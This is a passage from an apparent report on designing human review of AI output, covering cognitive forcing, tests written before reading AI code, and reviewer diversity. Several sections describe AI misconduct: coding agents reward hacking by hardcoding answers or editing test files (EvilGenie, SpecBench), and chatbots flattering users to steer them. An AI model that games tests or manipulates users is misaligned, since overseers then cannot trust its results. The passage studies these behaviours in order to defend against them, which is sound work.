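The difference may arise because a bad plan often rests on a wrong assumption about the task. The assumptions question directs reviewers to that likely source of error, while the what-if question starts from the plan and concerns its consequences. The assumptions question also had multiple-choice answers, which might have hinted at what was wrong.

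### Warnings and written replies

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) compared a plain warning with one that required a written response. The 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to steer them, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. A separate program monitored the conversation and warned some participants when it detected an attempt to steer them.

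Participants without warnings followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. A plain warning at the right moment lowered this to 53.7%. Participants who also had to write a reply to the warning followed 63.0%, not significantly different from either other group's rate. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect in either direction. Still, the results give designers a reason to try a well-timed warning before asking for written reflection.

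Prompts can be questions as well as warnings. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment by Danry and colleagues (2023) in which people judged the logic of statements better when the AI phrased its assessment as a question than when it gave a causal explanation or no feedback.

They also cite Vejandla and colleagues (2026), who tested three forcing interventions on judgments about the risk of violence in psychiatry. Among 373 participants, the interventions did not reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

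The type of judgment may explain part of this. In the meal experiment, the photograph contained the evidence, so participants who looked harder could find the AI's mistake. A prediction about a patient's future behaviour may offer no comparable evidence to examine, so thinking longer would do little to expose a wrong recommendation.

### Why reflection on a visible answer is not independent

A reviewer who pauses after reading the AI's answer may think harder, but still starts from that answer. A radiologist who has just read "pneumonia" will look for signs of pneumonia, and may look less carefully for a fracture. The pause can prevent careless acceptance without preventing this biased search.

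*Suicide Risk Assessments*, a critique of tools that rate psychiatric patients, similarly argues that a high-risk rating can carry unjustified weight in later decisions, including whether to restrict the patient's liberty. Clinicians usually think carefully about these decisions, but they already know the rating when they make them.

A visible answer can also influence what people write in their own words. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) had 47 people write about a short story, sometimes with an AI's suggestion. They compared every text with the same suggestion, including texts by people who hadn't seen it. Participants who saw a complete suggested answer wrote texts that were closer to it in wording and sentiment. Welzel and Vincent then built an editor that shows writers how similar their text is to the AI's. The four students who tried it seemed more aware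 of the AI's influence, though their texts could still be influenced by it.

In the meal experiment, two of the forcing forms hid the suggestion for a while, but neither recorded an answer before showing it. A participant could click the button at once, or spend the 30 seconds doing something else, and the data would look the same as if they had thought about the question.

The participants who answered first judged independently, so their first answers should have been about as good as those of people without AI, who found the right ingredient on 49% of the questions the AI got wrong. Yet the final answers of the three forcing groups combined were right on only 27% of those questions, with no significant difference between the groups. Many people who answered first therefore probably found the right ingredient and then switched to a wrong one. The veterinary radiologists, by contrast, almost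 never changed their answers.

A reviewer's judgment is independent only until they see the AI's answer, so a system that keeps only their final answer will lose much of the benefit of asking for a first judgment.

### Which form suits which review

| Form | What the reviewer must do | Effect on over-reliance | Is the judgment independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer on request | Click a button | Lower than with simple explanations* | Only if the reviewer decides before clicking |
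| Own answer first | Do the task without help | Lower than with simple explanations* | Yes, until the AI's answer appears |
| 30-second wait | Wait on every case | Lower than with simple explanations* | Only if the reviewer decides while waiting |
| Partial explanation | Complete the AI's reasoning | Between no explanation and a full one | No |
| Question about a plan's assumptions | Examine at least one step | Lower than with a what-if question or none | No |
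| Written reply to a warning | Write a response | No clear gain over the warning alone | No |

*Buçinca and colleagues found this for the three forms together.

When a reviewer can answer the question alone and a missed mistake would have serious consequences, the best form of cognitive forcing is to have them record their own answer before seeing the AI's. Only this form produces an independent judgment to compare with the AI's, but it also takes the most work and may lead reviewers to rely on the AI too little.

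Asking about assumptions suits plans, drafts and other artifacts, which the reviewer has to see anyway. The question should be about a specific step, and one good question seems better than several. When a reviewer can check the AI's solution quickly, as with a route or a calculation, a full explanation is better than a partial one.

The argument for a mandatory wait is weaker. At 30 seconds per case, a reviewer with 200 cases a day would spend 100 minutes waiting, and nothing ensures they would use the time to think. Showing the AI's answer only on request adds little delay, but reviewers in a hurry may request it every time.

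Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only on the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision, based on the AI's uncertainty and the person's need for cognition. This would limit the annoyance and the lost accuracy on cases that the AI gets right. But it would miss the AI's confident mistakes, and reviewers might learn to assume that an answer without a forcing step is safe.

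### Lay participants and experts

Buçinca and colleagues studied people who earned $2.50 for about 15 minutes of work on an everyday task with no consequences. Buçinca and colleagues expect their results to generalise because experts also rely on shortcuts. Experts also follow wrong AI advice, but cognitive forcing may affect them differently.

Experts may be more likely than lay people to reject good advice. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted an AI's triage recommendations more and accepted them more often when these matched their own judgment. Those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical when the AI disagreed. A forcing step that strengthens an expert's own view could add to this scepticism, whereas lay people without a firm view have less to defend. De Brito Duarte and Campos, in *Looking For Cognitive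 Bias In AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, note more generally that forcing can reduce some biases and worsen others.

Experts also see far more cases than participants in a short experiment. *Who Does What?*, a paper about the roles that people give language models, cites work suggesting that cognitive forcing can sometimes make over-reliance worse, and mentions alert fatigue among physicians. Someone who sees the same prompt hundreds of times may answer it without thinking, and under time pressure may look for a way around it.

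Experts' fast judgments are often good. Making a radiologist reason slowly about an image that they would have read correctly at a glance takes time and may not improve the answer. The lay participants' gains came from a task on which they were right less than half the time without help, so those gains are weak evidence of how much a skilled reviewer would benefit.

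## Writing specifications and tests before reading AI-generated code

Reviewing AI-generated code exposes a programmer to the AI's interpretation of the task. Someone who reads `days < 30` in a refund program sees that the program refuses refunds on day 30, and may adopt that rule if they had no view before. Hiding the AI's comments or confidence doesn't remove this influence.

A reviewer can decide what the code should do before reading it. For example, the reviewer can write down how much the program should refund if a parcel arrived on 1 March and the customer asks for a refund on 31 March. That answer is an independent first judgment, and a test puts it in a form that a computer can check. Writing tests first therefore turns part of an artifact review into an answer review.

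### The procedure

1. **State the behaviour.** The reviewer writes a specification, which lists the program's inputs, its outputs and anything it must never do. This should come from the contract, the policy or the person who asked for the program.
2. **Write examples.** Each one pairs a specific input with the expected result. The most useful examples lie on either side of a limit, such as the last day of a deadline and the day after.
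3. **Write general properties.** These are statements that should hold for every input, such as "the refund never exceeds the price". A computer can check them on thousands of random inputs.
4. **Keep some tests from the AI.** The AI gets the whole specification but only some of the tests.
5. **Run all the tests**, using a copy that the AI can't edit.
6. **Read the code.** The reviewer now looks for problems that the tests couldn't reveal, such as a security hole or an unexpected change to a customer's record.

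The system should store the specification and tests before it shows the code. If a test fails, either the code or the test may be wrong, and the reviewer should check the specification or ask the person who set the requirements. The reviewer must log a reason for changing a test, as a forensic examiner must for changing notes.

### A refund rule with a boundary date

Suppose an online shop promises a "full refund within 30 days of delivery" and asks an AI to write code that applies this rule. The promise doesn't make clear whether the day of delivery is day 0 or day 1, or whether day 30 counts. The reviewer asks the shop's manager, who says delivery is day 0 and day 30 counts.

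The specification is then short. The inputs are the price, the delivery date and the request date. The output is the full price up to and including day 30, and nothing afterwards. The program must never pay out more than the price, and it must report an error if the request is dated before the delivery. The reviewer writes six examples for a £40 item:

| Delivered | Refund requested | Day | Expected result | Shown to the AI? |
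|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | 28 February 2027 | – | Error | Yes |
| 1 March 2027 | 1 March 2027 | 0 | £40 | Yes |
| 1 March 2027 | 30 March 2027 | 29 | £40 | Yes |
| 1 March 2027 | 31 March 2027 | 30 | £40 | No |
| 1 March 2027 | 1 April 2027 | 31 | £0 | Yes |
| 10 February 2028 | 11 March 2028 | 30 | £40 | No |

The reviewer adds three properties: the refund is always either zero or the full price, a later request never gets a larger refund, and moving both dates by the same number of days doesn't change the result. The third would expose a program that treats 30 days as a calendar month, because months differ in length.

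The AI writes this:

```python
def refund(price, delivered, requested):
    if requested < delivered:
        raise ValueError("Request is dated before delivery")
    days = (requested - delivered).days
    if days < 30:
        return price
    return 0
```

The program passes all four tests that the AI saw and satisfies all three properties. It fails both withheld tests because `days < 30` excludes day 30. The correct condition is `days <= 30`.

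Suppose another reviewer reads the code before writing tests. This reviewer sees `days < 30`, concludes that refunds stop on day 30, and writes a test that expects £0 for a request on 31 March. The test passes. Adding tests for day 29 and for a request dated before delivery covers every line of the program, so the code looks thoroughly tested. If someone later corrects the condition, the 31 March test will fail, and they may think their correction broke something.

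A reviewer who already knew that the rule includes day 30 could have caught the mistake just by reading the code. Reading it first is dangerous mainly when the reviewer hasn't yet decided what the rule means and so adopts the code's interpretation.

The reviewer can still add tests after reading the code, since reading it may bring to mind inputs that nobody had thought of, such as a missing delivery date. The expected result for each new input should come from the specification.

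### When tests come from faulty code

Most of the evidence that tests copy mistakes in the code comes from language models, which many programmers now use to write tests. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, asked eleven models to write tests for several sets of programming tasks. On one set, 80.4% of the tests were correct when the models saw the task description with correct code, compared with 57.1% when the code was faulty. The share of faulty programs that the tests exposed fell from 87.4% to 75.0%.

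Coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run, fell only from 98.4% to 91.7%, so a manager tracking coverage would have noticed little. On 41 tasks from real software projects, the tests found 13.5% of the bugs when the models saw correct code and 7.1% when they saw faulty code.

*Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) found a similar weakness when models judged existing tests. In one case, a model rejected a test's expected value because it had worked out from the code that the method should return −2.

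Newer models still write less effective tests when the tests come after faulty code. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) had five models write short programs and then generated tests for the faulty ones. Tests written before any code exposed about 25% of the faults, compared with 14% for tests written after the faulty code. Asking the models to reason step by step made no apparent difference.

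Both rates are low partly because the researchers chose faults that were hard to expose. Even so, the independent tests missed three quarters of them. A model that misreads a task when writing the program may make the same mistake when writing the tests.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, studied larger programs. They inserted small faults, such as a changed comparison or constant, into 145 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared program) from three widely used Python projects. They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed but that some test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, then wrote tests from the faulty code, and the researchers ran each test on both the faulty and the original version.

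| What the test did | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked the fault in (passed on faulty code, failed on correct code) | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Revealed the fault (failed on faulty code, passed on correct code) | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passed on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Failed on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

In one case, the inserted fault reversed a check for a missing optional setting, so an ordinary call to the function produced an error. The model wrote a test that required the error.

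Tools of this kind, which accept only tests that pass on the current code, would normally also discard the tests that revealed faults. The researchers kept the failing tests to count them.

Between 83% and 91% of the tests that locked in a fault still did so at the end of the period studied, partly because the researchers put the same fault back into each later version of the code. The projects' own tests later exposed few of these faults (36% in SciPy but only 8% in pandas and 6% in Qiskit), which is a more informative result.

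Asking a model to describe the code and then writing tests from the description doesn't make the tests independent, because the description still derives from the code, as the review *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) points out. Descriptions from outside the code are more useful. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma (2026) gave five models plain-language requirements for ten real bugs, without the code. The models' expected results matched the requirements better than they matched the code, though quality varied widely between bugs and models. Ma wrote each requirement by looking at how programmers had fixed the bug, so it described exactly the behaviour in question, which real requirements rarely do.

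### Approving expected results before seeing the code

In TiCoder, a system from Microsoft Research, the AI proposes tests and the user judges them. The AI writes several versions of a program without showing them to the user, finds an input for which they produce different results, and asks the user whether a proposed result is right. It then discards the versions that conflict with the answer. *Intent Formalization* (2026) gives the example of a request to "find the shared elements from two lists". For the lists [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3], one proposed result is [2, 2]. By rejecting it, the user tells the system to leave out duplicates, which the request didn't mention.

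Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, tested this with 15 programmers from industry and universities. In each of three tasks, participants looked for the correct program, if there was one, among up to five versions. GPT-3.5 had written four faulty versions, and the fifth was a correct solution from the exercise set that supplied the tasks. For one task, participants saw all five versions at once. For another, they first judged two proposed results as right or wrong, and for the third, they first supplied two results themselves.

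| Procedure | Correct judgments | Average time | Reported mental load (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| See all the programs at once | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
| First judge proposed results | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
| First supply the results | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

Only the 84% result differs significantly from the 40% result, and the differences in time could be due to chance. Participants reported significantly less mental load with both TiCoder versions. Those who used TiCoder had fewer programs to compare, usually three or four instead of five, so the gain may come as much from the shorter list as from having thought about the task beforehand.

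People made more mistakes when they had to supply results themselves than when they judged proposed results. One task asked for the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6 the answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as a proposed result accepted it, but half of those who had to work out the result answered 3. Nobody saw 3 as a proposed result, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have rejected it. In another task, they rejected the wrong results that the system proposed.

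A user's mistake can be costly, because TiCoder then discards every correct program. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore recommend letting people skip a question.

TiCoder users judge results before seeing any code, but they don't choose the questions. None of these experiments compared reviewers who wrote their own tests before opening the code with reviewers who wrote them afterwards. The case for writing tests first rests on the results for models and the research on anchoring.

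### Why some tests should stay hidden

A coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code on its own, can revise a program until it passes every test the agent can see, even if the program is still wrong. *SpecBench* (2026) gave agents a specification and visible tests that each covered one feature, then used withheld tests to check the same features in combination. Every leading agent passed essentially all the visible tests but fewer of the withheld ones. The gap between the two pass rates grew by 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the size of the code.

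A refund program might have the same weakness. It could pass separate tests for deadlines and discount codes but refund the wrong amount when a customer returns one of two discounted items on day 30.

*SpecBench* uses the gap between visible and hidden test results to measure reward hacking, which means scoring well on a test without doing the task it stands for. However, *Countdown-Code* (2026) warns that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones isn't by itself evidence of reward hacking, since an ordinary mistake can produce the same result. In either case, the reviewer shouldn't approve the program.

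Some agents cheat openly. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems in a setting where they could write the expected answers into the code or edit the test files. They observed explicit reward hacking by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. A language model acting as judge was very good at detecting the clear cases, and hidden tests added little. This is one reason to read the code even after it has passed every test. A reader would easily notice a line that returns £40 whenever the delivery date is 1 March.

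If the reviewer shows the AI a hidden test that its program failed, the AI may fix only that case. It is safer to point the AI to the sentence in the specification that the program violated, and to write a new hidden test for the next attempt.

### Mistakes that the reviewer and the AI share

If the manager had wrongly told the reviewer that the limit was 28 days, the AI's program could pass all the reviewer's tests even though both were wrong. Tests check the code against the specification, so they can't reveal a mistake in the specification.

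A reviewer who writes tests from a good specification may still forget the same case that the AI forgot. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, 27 separately written programs often failed on the same inputs, and about half of the faults involved two or more programs. The specification had already been through an earlier experiment and a round of corrections, and Knight and Leveson believed that none of the shared faults came from it. When they asked the programmers which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

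Adding more random tests may not help much. All 27 programs in Knight and Leveson's study had passed 200 random tests before the main experiment. One used the wrong index for a list of coordinates and failed 1,297 of the million tests that followed. At that rate, 200 random tests would have only about a 23% chance of catching the mistake. Knight and Leveson mention mishandled boundary conditions as a typical shared mistake, which is a good reason to choose boundary examples deliberately.

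Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 screening tests. At least two programs failed on the same input for 429 of a million inputs, whereas about 115 would be expected if the failures were unrelated. There were 158 pairs of programs from different agents in which both sometimes failed, and in 87 of those pairs the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs (phi = 1).

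Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. The most common error looks more like a geometry mistake, because many programs calculated the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. Another error did come from the specification, which didn't say which of two equivalent ways to measure an angle programs should use, and rounding made their results differ in borderline cases.

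Partly independent checks were still useful. When Ron and colleagues combined the outputs of three programs by voting, the average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131. Similarly, a reviewer's tests can be worth writing even if they miss some of the AI's mistakes. Someone who knows the policy better than the reviewer may also think of cases that both the reviewer and the AI missed.

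### Tests that reject correct code

Correct code can also fail a test because the test is wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems that AI companies used to compare coding models. A model sees a description of each problem and must write a solution that passes tests it can't see. Three experts screened each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems, each reviewed by at least six engineers. At least 59.4% had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. OpenAI chose the 138 because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts, so the figure doesn't apply to the whole set. If none of the other 362 problems had a flaw, the rate across all 500 would still be about 16%.

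The audit found two main types of flaw. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests were too narrow and accepted only solutions written in a particular way. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name failed. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked behaviour that the description left out. One set of tests came from a change that fixed three problems, but the description covered only one.

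These tests accompanied a solution that a programmer had already written, and the narrow ones repeated its details. Tests that copy an AI's bugs have a similar problem, because their expected results also come from one particular program. A reviewer can avoid much of this by tying each test to a sentence in the specification and giving the AI all of those sentences. For example, if a hidden test needs a function with a certain name, the specification has to state that name.

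OpenAI also found that the models it tested had seen some of the problems and solutions in training, and recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are also broken. A team that automatically rejects any code that fails a test will therefore sometimes reject good code, even if experts have checked the tests.

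### What it costs and when it is worth it

In the TiCoder experiment, judging expected results didn't add noticeable time, but each task was a single function with two ready-made tests. Writing tests from scratch takes longer, and Fakhoury and colleagues cite earlier research in which people found it hard to come up with enough tests in advance. Knight and Leveson's programmers spent an average of 26.6 hours debugging and testing their programs and 15.7 hours designing and writing them. When an AI writes the code, checking it may take most of the human time.

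The amount of extra work depends on what the team already does. If reviewers write their own tests anyway, writing them before opening the code adds little work, apart from reworking the occasional test that doesn't fit how the AI structured the program. If the AI currently writes all the tests, writing them is new work for the reviewers. A compromise that takes less work is to have an AI draft tests from the specification in a separate conversation, without the code, and have the reviewers check the expected results. Konstantinou and colleagues' results suggest that such tests would catch more faults than tests written with the code in view, though still only a minority of the difficult ones.

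Suppose that writing a specification and tests first adds 30 minutes to each change, and that once in 20 changes this catches an error the usual review would have missed. Each additional error caught takes 10 hours of work, which is worthwhile for a program that issues thousands of refunds but far too much for a script that renames holiday photos.

The practice is most useful for rules that someone can state in advance and that are easy to get slightly wrong, such as deadlines, prices, tax thresholds and access permissions. It is less useful when people only discover what they want by trying the program, as with the layout of a web page. In a large change, the reviewer can write tests first for the few rules where a mistake would be serious, and review the rest in the usual way.

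## Assigning reviewers with different expertise

A reviewer who writes tests before reading the AI's code can still miss the same case the AI missed. Procedures like this can keep the AI from influencing the reviewer, but if both would have made the same mistake independently, catching it takes a reviewer with different expertise.

### When a weaker reviewer catches more

Suppose again that an AI gets 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases wrong. A manager can hire a specialist who is right on 90% of cases but repeats 60 of the AI's mistakes, or a generalist who is right on 80% but whose errors are unrelated to the AI's. The table also includes a coin toss for comparison.

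| Reviewer | Accuracy | AI errors caught (of 100) | Objections to correct answers (of 900) | Joint errors | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist, shares the AI's errors | 90% | 40 | 40 | 60 | 0.56 |
| Generalist, unrelated errors | 80% | 80 | 180 | 20 | 0 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50 | 450 | 50 | 0 |

If the reviewer makes the final decision, the specialist is the better choice, leaving 100 wrong answers compared with the generalist's 200. If a tiebreaker settles disagreements between the reviewer and the AI, the generalist is the better choice as long as the tiebreaker is right on more than about 78% of disputed cases. A perfect tiebreaker would leave 60 errors with the specialist and 20 with the generalist. A tiebreaker who gets a tenth of the disputed cases wrong would leave 68 errors with the specialist and 46 with the generalist.

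The coin catches more of the AI's errors than the specialist does, but it also sends half of all cases to the tiebreaker. The tiebreaker would have to be right on about 98% of those cases for the coin to give better results than the specialist. A phi of 0 is therefore useful only if the reviewer knows something about the subject.

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) found a similar pattern when language models reviewed other models' answers. Models that reviewed their own work flagged the most errors, but this didn't improve final accuracy. A cheaper reviewer from a different model family produced the largest gain. It was also at least as good at choosing which answers to reject, so different blind spots may not be the only reason for the gain.

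### Ways to make reviewers differ

Take an AI-written plan for a patient going home after a hip operation. A manager could vary the reviewers in four ways:

- **Field of training:** A surgeon may notice a wrong instruction about putting weight on the leg, and a pharmacist may notice a dangerous combination of drugs.
- **Role or reading task:** One nurse could check the plan as the patient who has to follow it, and another as the family doctor who takes over the care.
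- **Source material:** If the hospital's medication list is wrong, everyone who relies on it will make the same mistake as the AI. A reviewer who asks the patient what they take can catch it.
- **Familiarity with the AI tool:** A regular user may know the tool's typical mistakes but may also have come to expect its answers. A newcomer has neither the knowledge nor the habit.

Reviewers' expertise has to differ in ways that are relevant to the task. Page (2007), in *Making the Difference*, gives the example of a car company's engineers, who together could predict which of two designs will last longer but not which will sell. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, suggest dividing oversight by role. An operator might check single outputs, a domain expert might check borderline cases, and developers might watch the system's behaviour over time.

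People and AI systems seem to notice different things in some kinds of review. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found that human and AI reviewers of research papers flagged largely different paragraphs. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that either group's flags were correct.

### Perspective-based reading

Software engineers have been assigning reviewers different reading tasks since the 1990s. In perspective-based reading, each member of a team inspects the same document from the perspective of someone who will use it, such as a customer, a designer or a tester. A tester might try to write a test for each requirement and find that "the system responds quickly" is too vague to test. A customer might work through a purchase and find that the document never explains how to cancel one.

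Regnell, Runeson and Thelin (2000), in *Are the perspectives really different?*, describe the assumption behind giving readers different perspectives, which is that they should find different defects, and so more defects in total than if they did the same amount of reading from one perspective.

The early evidence was favourable. Ciolkowski, Differding and colleagues (1997) reported that an experiment with software professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center had validated the method. Other researchers then repeated the experiment, often with students.

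Ciolkowski (2009), in *What do we know about perspective-based reading?*, combined the available experiments on team performance and found no clear benefit. On requirements documents, teams that used perspectives did better than teams with no set method but worse than teams with a checklist. Ciolkowski also found strong signs of researcher bias, so the favourable results may partly reflect who ran the experiments. Results on program code may be better. In three studies with 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom, teams that used perspectives found more defects than teams with checklists, at lower cost per defect.

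The results may be mixed because a reading task changes what people look for but not what they know. A programmer who reads as a tester still has a programmer's knowledge. A checklist also directs attention, so a good checklist is a better baseline than unguided reading for a manager testing assigned perspectives on AI output.

### How experts and lay people respond to AI advice

Wrong advice misled physicians as well as the lay people in the meal experiment, so expertise doesn't reliably protect reviewers from it. Experts can also be too reluctant to follow the AI, as the veterinary radiologists who answered first seem to have been. Lay people may be easier to sway, but these experiments didn't give experts and lay people the same advice on the same task, so the tasks may explain the differences between the groups.

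Experts may notice that the AI is wrong without acting on it. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a system in which three language-model agents grade teaching videos. The researchers planted errors in its output and asked experts how much they agreed with each part. Average agreement was 2.73 for planted errors and 3.85 for correct output, and a randomly chosen planted error would score lower than a randomly chosen correct output 77% of the time. Yet the experts rarely revised their own ratings of the videos. A review system should therefore record how much reviewers agree with each part of the AI's output, because their final ratings may not reveal their doubts.

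A manager also can't rely on what people say about their own expertise. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people judged the meaning of the pronoun "they" in a text. Paid online workers who described themselves as experts in English were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for those who didn't. Local students with relevant training were right 80.8% of the time. The paper suggests that the recruitment website hadn't clearly defined expertise. A short test on cases with known answers would have avoided the problem.

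### Choosing reviewers by their past decisions

When there are no known answers, a manager can still learn something from how often reviewers agree with each other. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, show why. Suppose a colleague is right on 80% of yes-or-no cases, and everyone's errors are unrelated. A reviewer who is right on 90% will agree with the colleague when both are right (72% of cases) or both are wrong (2%), which makes 74%. A reviewer who is right on 70% will agree on only 62%. In general, if the two accuracies are *p* and *q*, the expected agreement is

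*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

This increases with the reviewer's accuracy whenever the colleague is right more than half the time.

Kurvers and colleagues tested whether people who agree more with others are also more accurate. They studied 101 radiologists reading mammograms, 40 dermatologists judging skin lesions, 90 people forecasting political events and 99 people guessing which of two cities was larger. The correlation between a person's average agreement with the others and their accuracy was 0.56 for the radiologists and 0.83 or 0.84 for the other groups. About 20 to 30 decisions per person were enough to identify the better judges. When groups of three decided by majority vote, groups whose members tended to agree did better than groups whose members tended to differ.

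The similar groups won mainly because their members were more accurate, so this result contradicts the case for different reviewers less than it seems to. Agreement also predicted accuracy only on cases that the majority got right, so it did not help to find the people who were right on cases that most got wrong, which Kurvers and colleagues call "wicked". Reviewers may be most likely to share the AI's mistake on these cases.

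Agreement with other people is therefore a reasonable first check of competence, but agreement with the AI is not, because a reviewer could agree with the AI on every case by copying its answers. The comparison should use only blind first judgments, because seeing the AI's answers may itself make reviewers agree with each other.

If a manager does have cases with known answers, it is better to count the AI errors each candidate catches that the team misses. Suppose the current reviewer catches 60 of the AI's 100 errors. One candidate catches 70, but the current reviewer already catches 55 of those. Another catches only 45, but the current reviewer catches just 15 of those. Adding the first candidate would raise the total to 75, while adding the second, who catches fewer errors alone, would raise it to 90.

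### Do diverse panels beat panels of top performers?

The best-known argument for diverse teams is a simulation by Lu Hong and Scott Page. *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004) reports that a randomly chosen team did better than a team of the best individuals.

*Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) rebuilt the model. A problem is a ring of 2,000 positions, each with a random height from 1 to 100 that represents the quality of an answer. A problem solver has a list of three step sizes between 1 and 12. A solver with the list 12, 4, 5 looks 12 positions ahead and moves there if that position is higher, then tries 4 and 5, and repeats this until no step leads higher. In a team, each member starts where the previous one stopped.

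Nine randomly chosen solvers reached an average height of 94.82, compared with 92.53 for the nine best individuals, and the random team did better in 97.6% of 1,000 runs. The best solvers tend to use the same step sizes, so they get stuck in the same places.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem. As Page explains it, a random team will almost always win under four conditions:

1. The problem is so hard that no individual always finds the best answer.
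2. Everyone in the pool has some relevant ability.
3. For any answer except the best one, somebody in the pool can find an improvement.
4. The pool is large, and the team has more than a handful of members.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson argues in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that the theorem is wrong as stated and trivial once corrected. The theorem needs a further assumption that no two answers are equally good. It then follows almost directly from its conditions, because the whole pool together always finds the best answer and the best individual sometimes doesn't. The proof also relies on drawing many copies of each solver, so a team of "the fifty best" is really fifty copies of one solver, which no employer could hire.

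Thompson also argues that the simulation shows the benefits of randomness, not diversity. The teams she built to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure did worse than the median random team. Grim and colleagues reply that this measure doesn't capture how many different step sizes a team has. The teams they built to cover as many step sizes as possible beat the random ones. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* also defends the theorem but accepts that Thompson's discussion of randomness is valuable.

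Grim and colleagues raise a more serious objection to using the result against experts. In the original model, a solver who does best on one ring may do very badly on the next, so the "best" solvers are just the luckiest. When they made neighbouring positions similar in height, the same step sizes worked well on many rings, as an expert's methods should. Teams of top performers then beat random teams, though narrowly (0.760 against 0.756 in one version). Random teams regained the lead when solvers could use a much wider range of step sizes, while reducing team size favoured the top performers. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models can't reliably show when.

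Most AI review differs from the original model. A radiologist who reads scans well this week will probably do so next week, and few organisations can afford nine reviewers per case. Solvers in the model also see immediately whether a new answer is better, whereas judging this is the hardest part of many reviews. The argument applies best when a reviewer can prove an objection, for instance with a failing test.

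Page's other result applies to numerical estimates and is always true. The squared error of a group's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates. Suppose a repair will cost £100,000. Two reviewers who estimate £110,000 and £80,000 average £95,000, which is £5,000 out. Two reviewers who estimate £110,000 and £120,000 have individual errors of the same size, but their average is £15,000 out because they err in the same direction.

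Page concludes that diversity matters as much as ability, but a manager can't always increase one without affecting the other. In the simulations in *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* (Luan, Katsikopoulos and Reimer, 2012), changes that made a group more diverse also made its members less accurate.

Evidence from real judgments supports using several people more clearly than it supports choosing diverse ones. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019) found in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* that the combined diagnoses of several non-specialists were more accurate than those of individual specialists on cases in the specialists' own field. Groups of specialists might have done even better. In *Improving face identification with specialist teams*, choosing people who did well on screening tests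 improved results modestly, and averaging their answers improved them further.

### Shared training, conferring and weak reviewers

Reviewers with different employers or job titles can still make the same mistakes if they learned from the same textbooks. A language model has probably learned from many of those textbooks too, so a second specialist may add less than someone with practical experience, such as a nurse who knows how patients actually take their medicine.

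Reviewers who discuss a case before answering can also lose their independence. Kurvers and colleagues simulated groups in which members followed one opinion leader to varying degrees. The more members followed the leader, the less their agreement indicated who was accurate. Reviewers should therefore record their own answers before discussing the case.

A weak reviewer can make a group worse, especially if everyone's vote counts equally. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs*, a study of spine images, cites experiments in which groups of people with similar ability did better than any member alone, while groups with very different abilities did worse than their best member. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2016), in *Boosting medical diagnostics by pooling independent judgments*, likewise found that similar accuracy among doctors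 was a key condition for pooling to improve breast and skin cancer diagnosis.

If reviewers only raise objections for a tiebreaker to settle, a weak reviewer mainly wastes the tiebreaker's time. Either way, a manager should first set a minimum accuracy, then choose the people who meet it and whose mistakes overlap least with the AI's.

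## Combining independent judgments and settling disagreements

Once the reviewer and the AI have each recorded an answer, some rule has to turn the two answers into one decision. Suppose a dermatologist thinks a mole has a 60% chance of being cancerous, and the AI gives it 10%. A clinic could settle the case in four ways:

- **Revision:** The dermatologist sees the AI's answer and decides whether to change their own.
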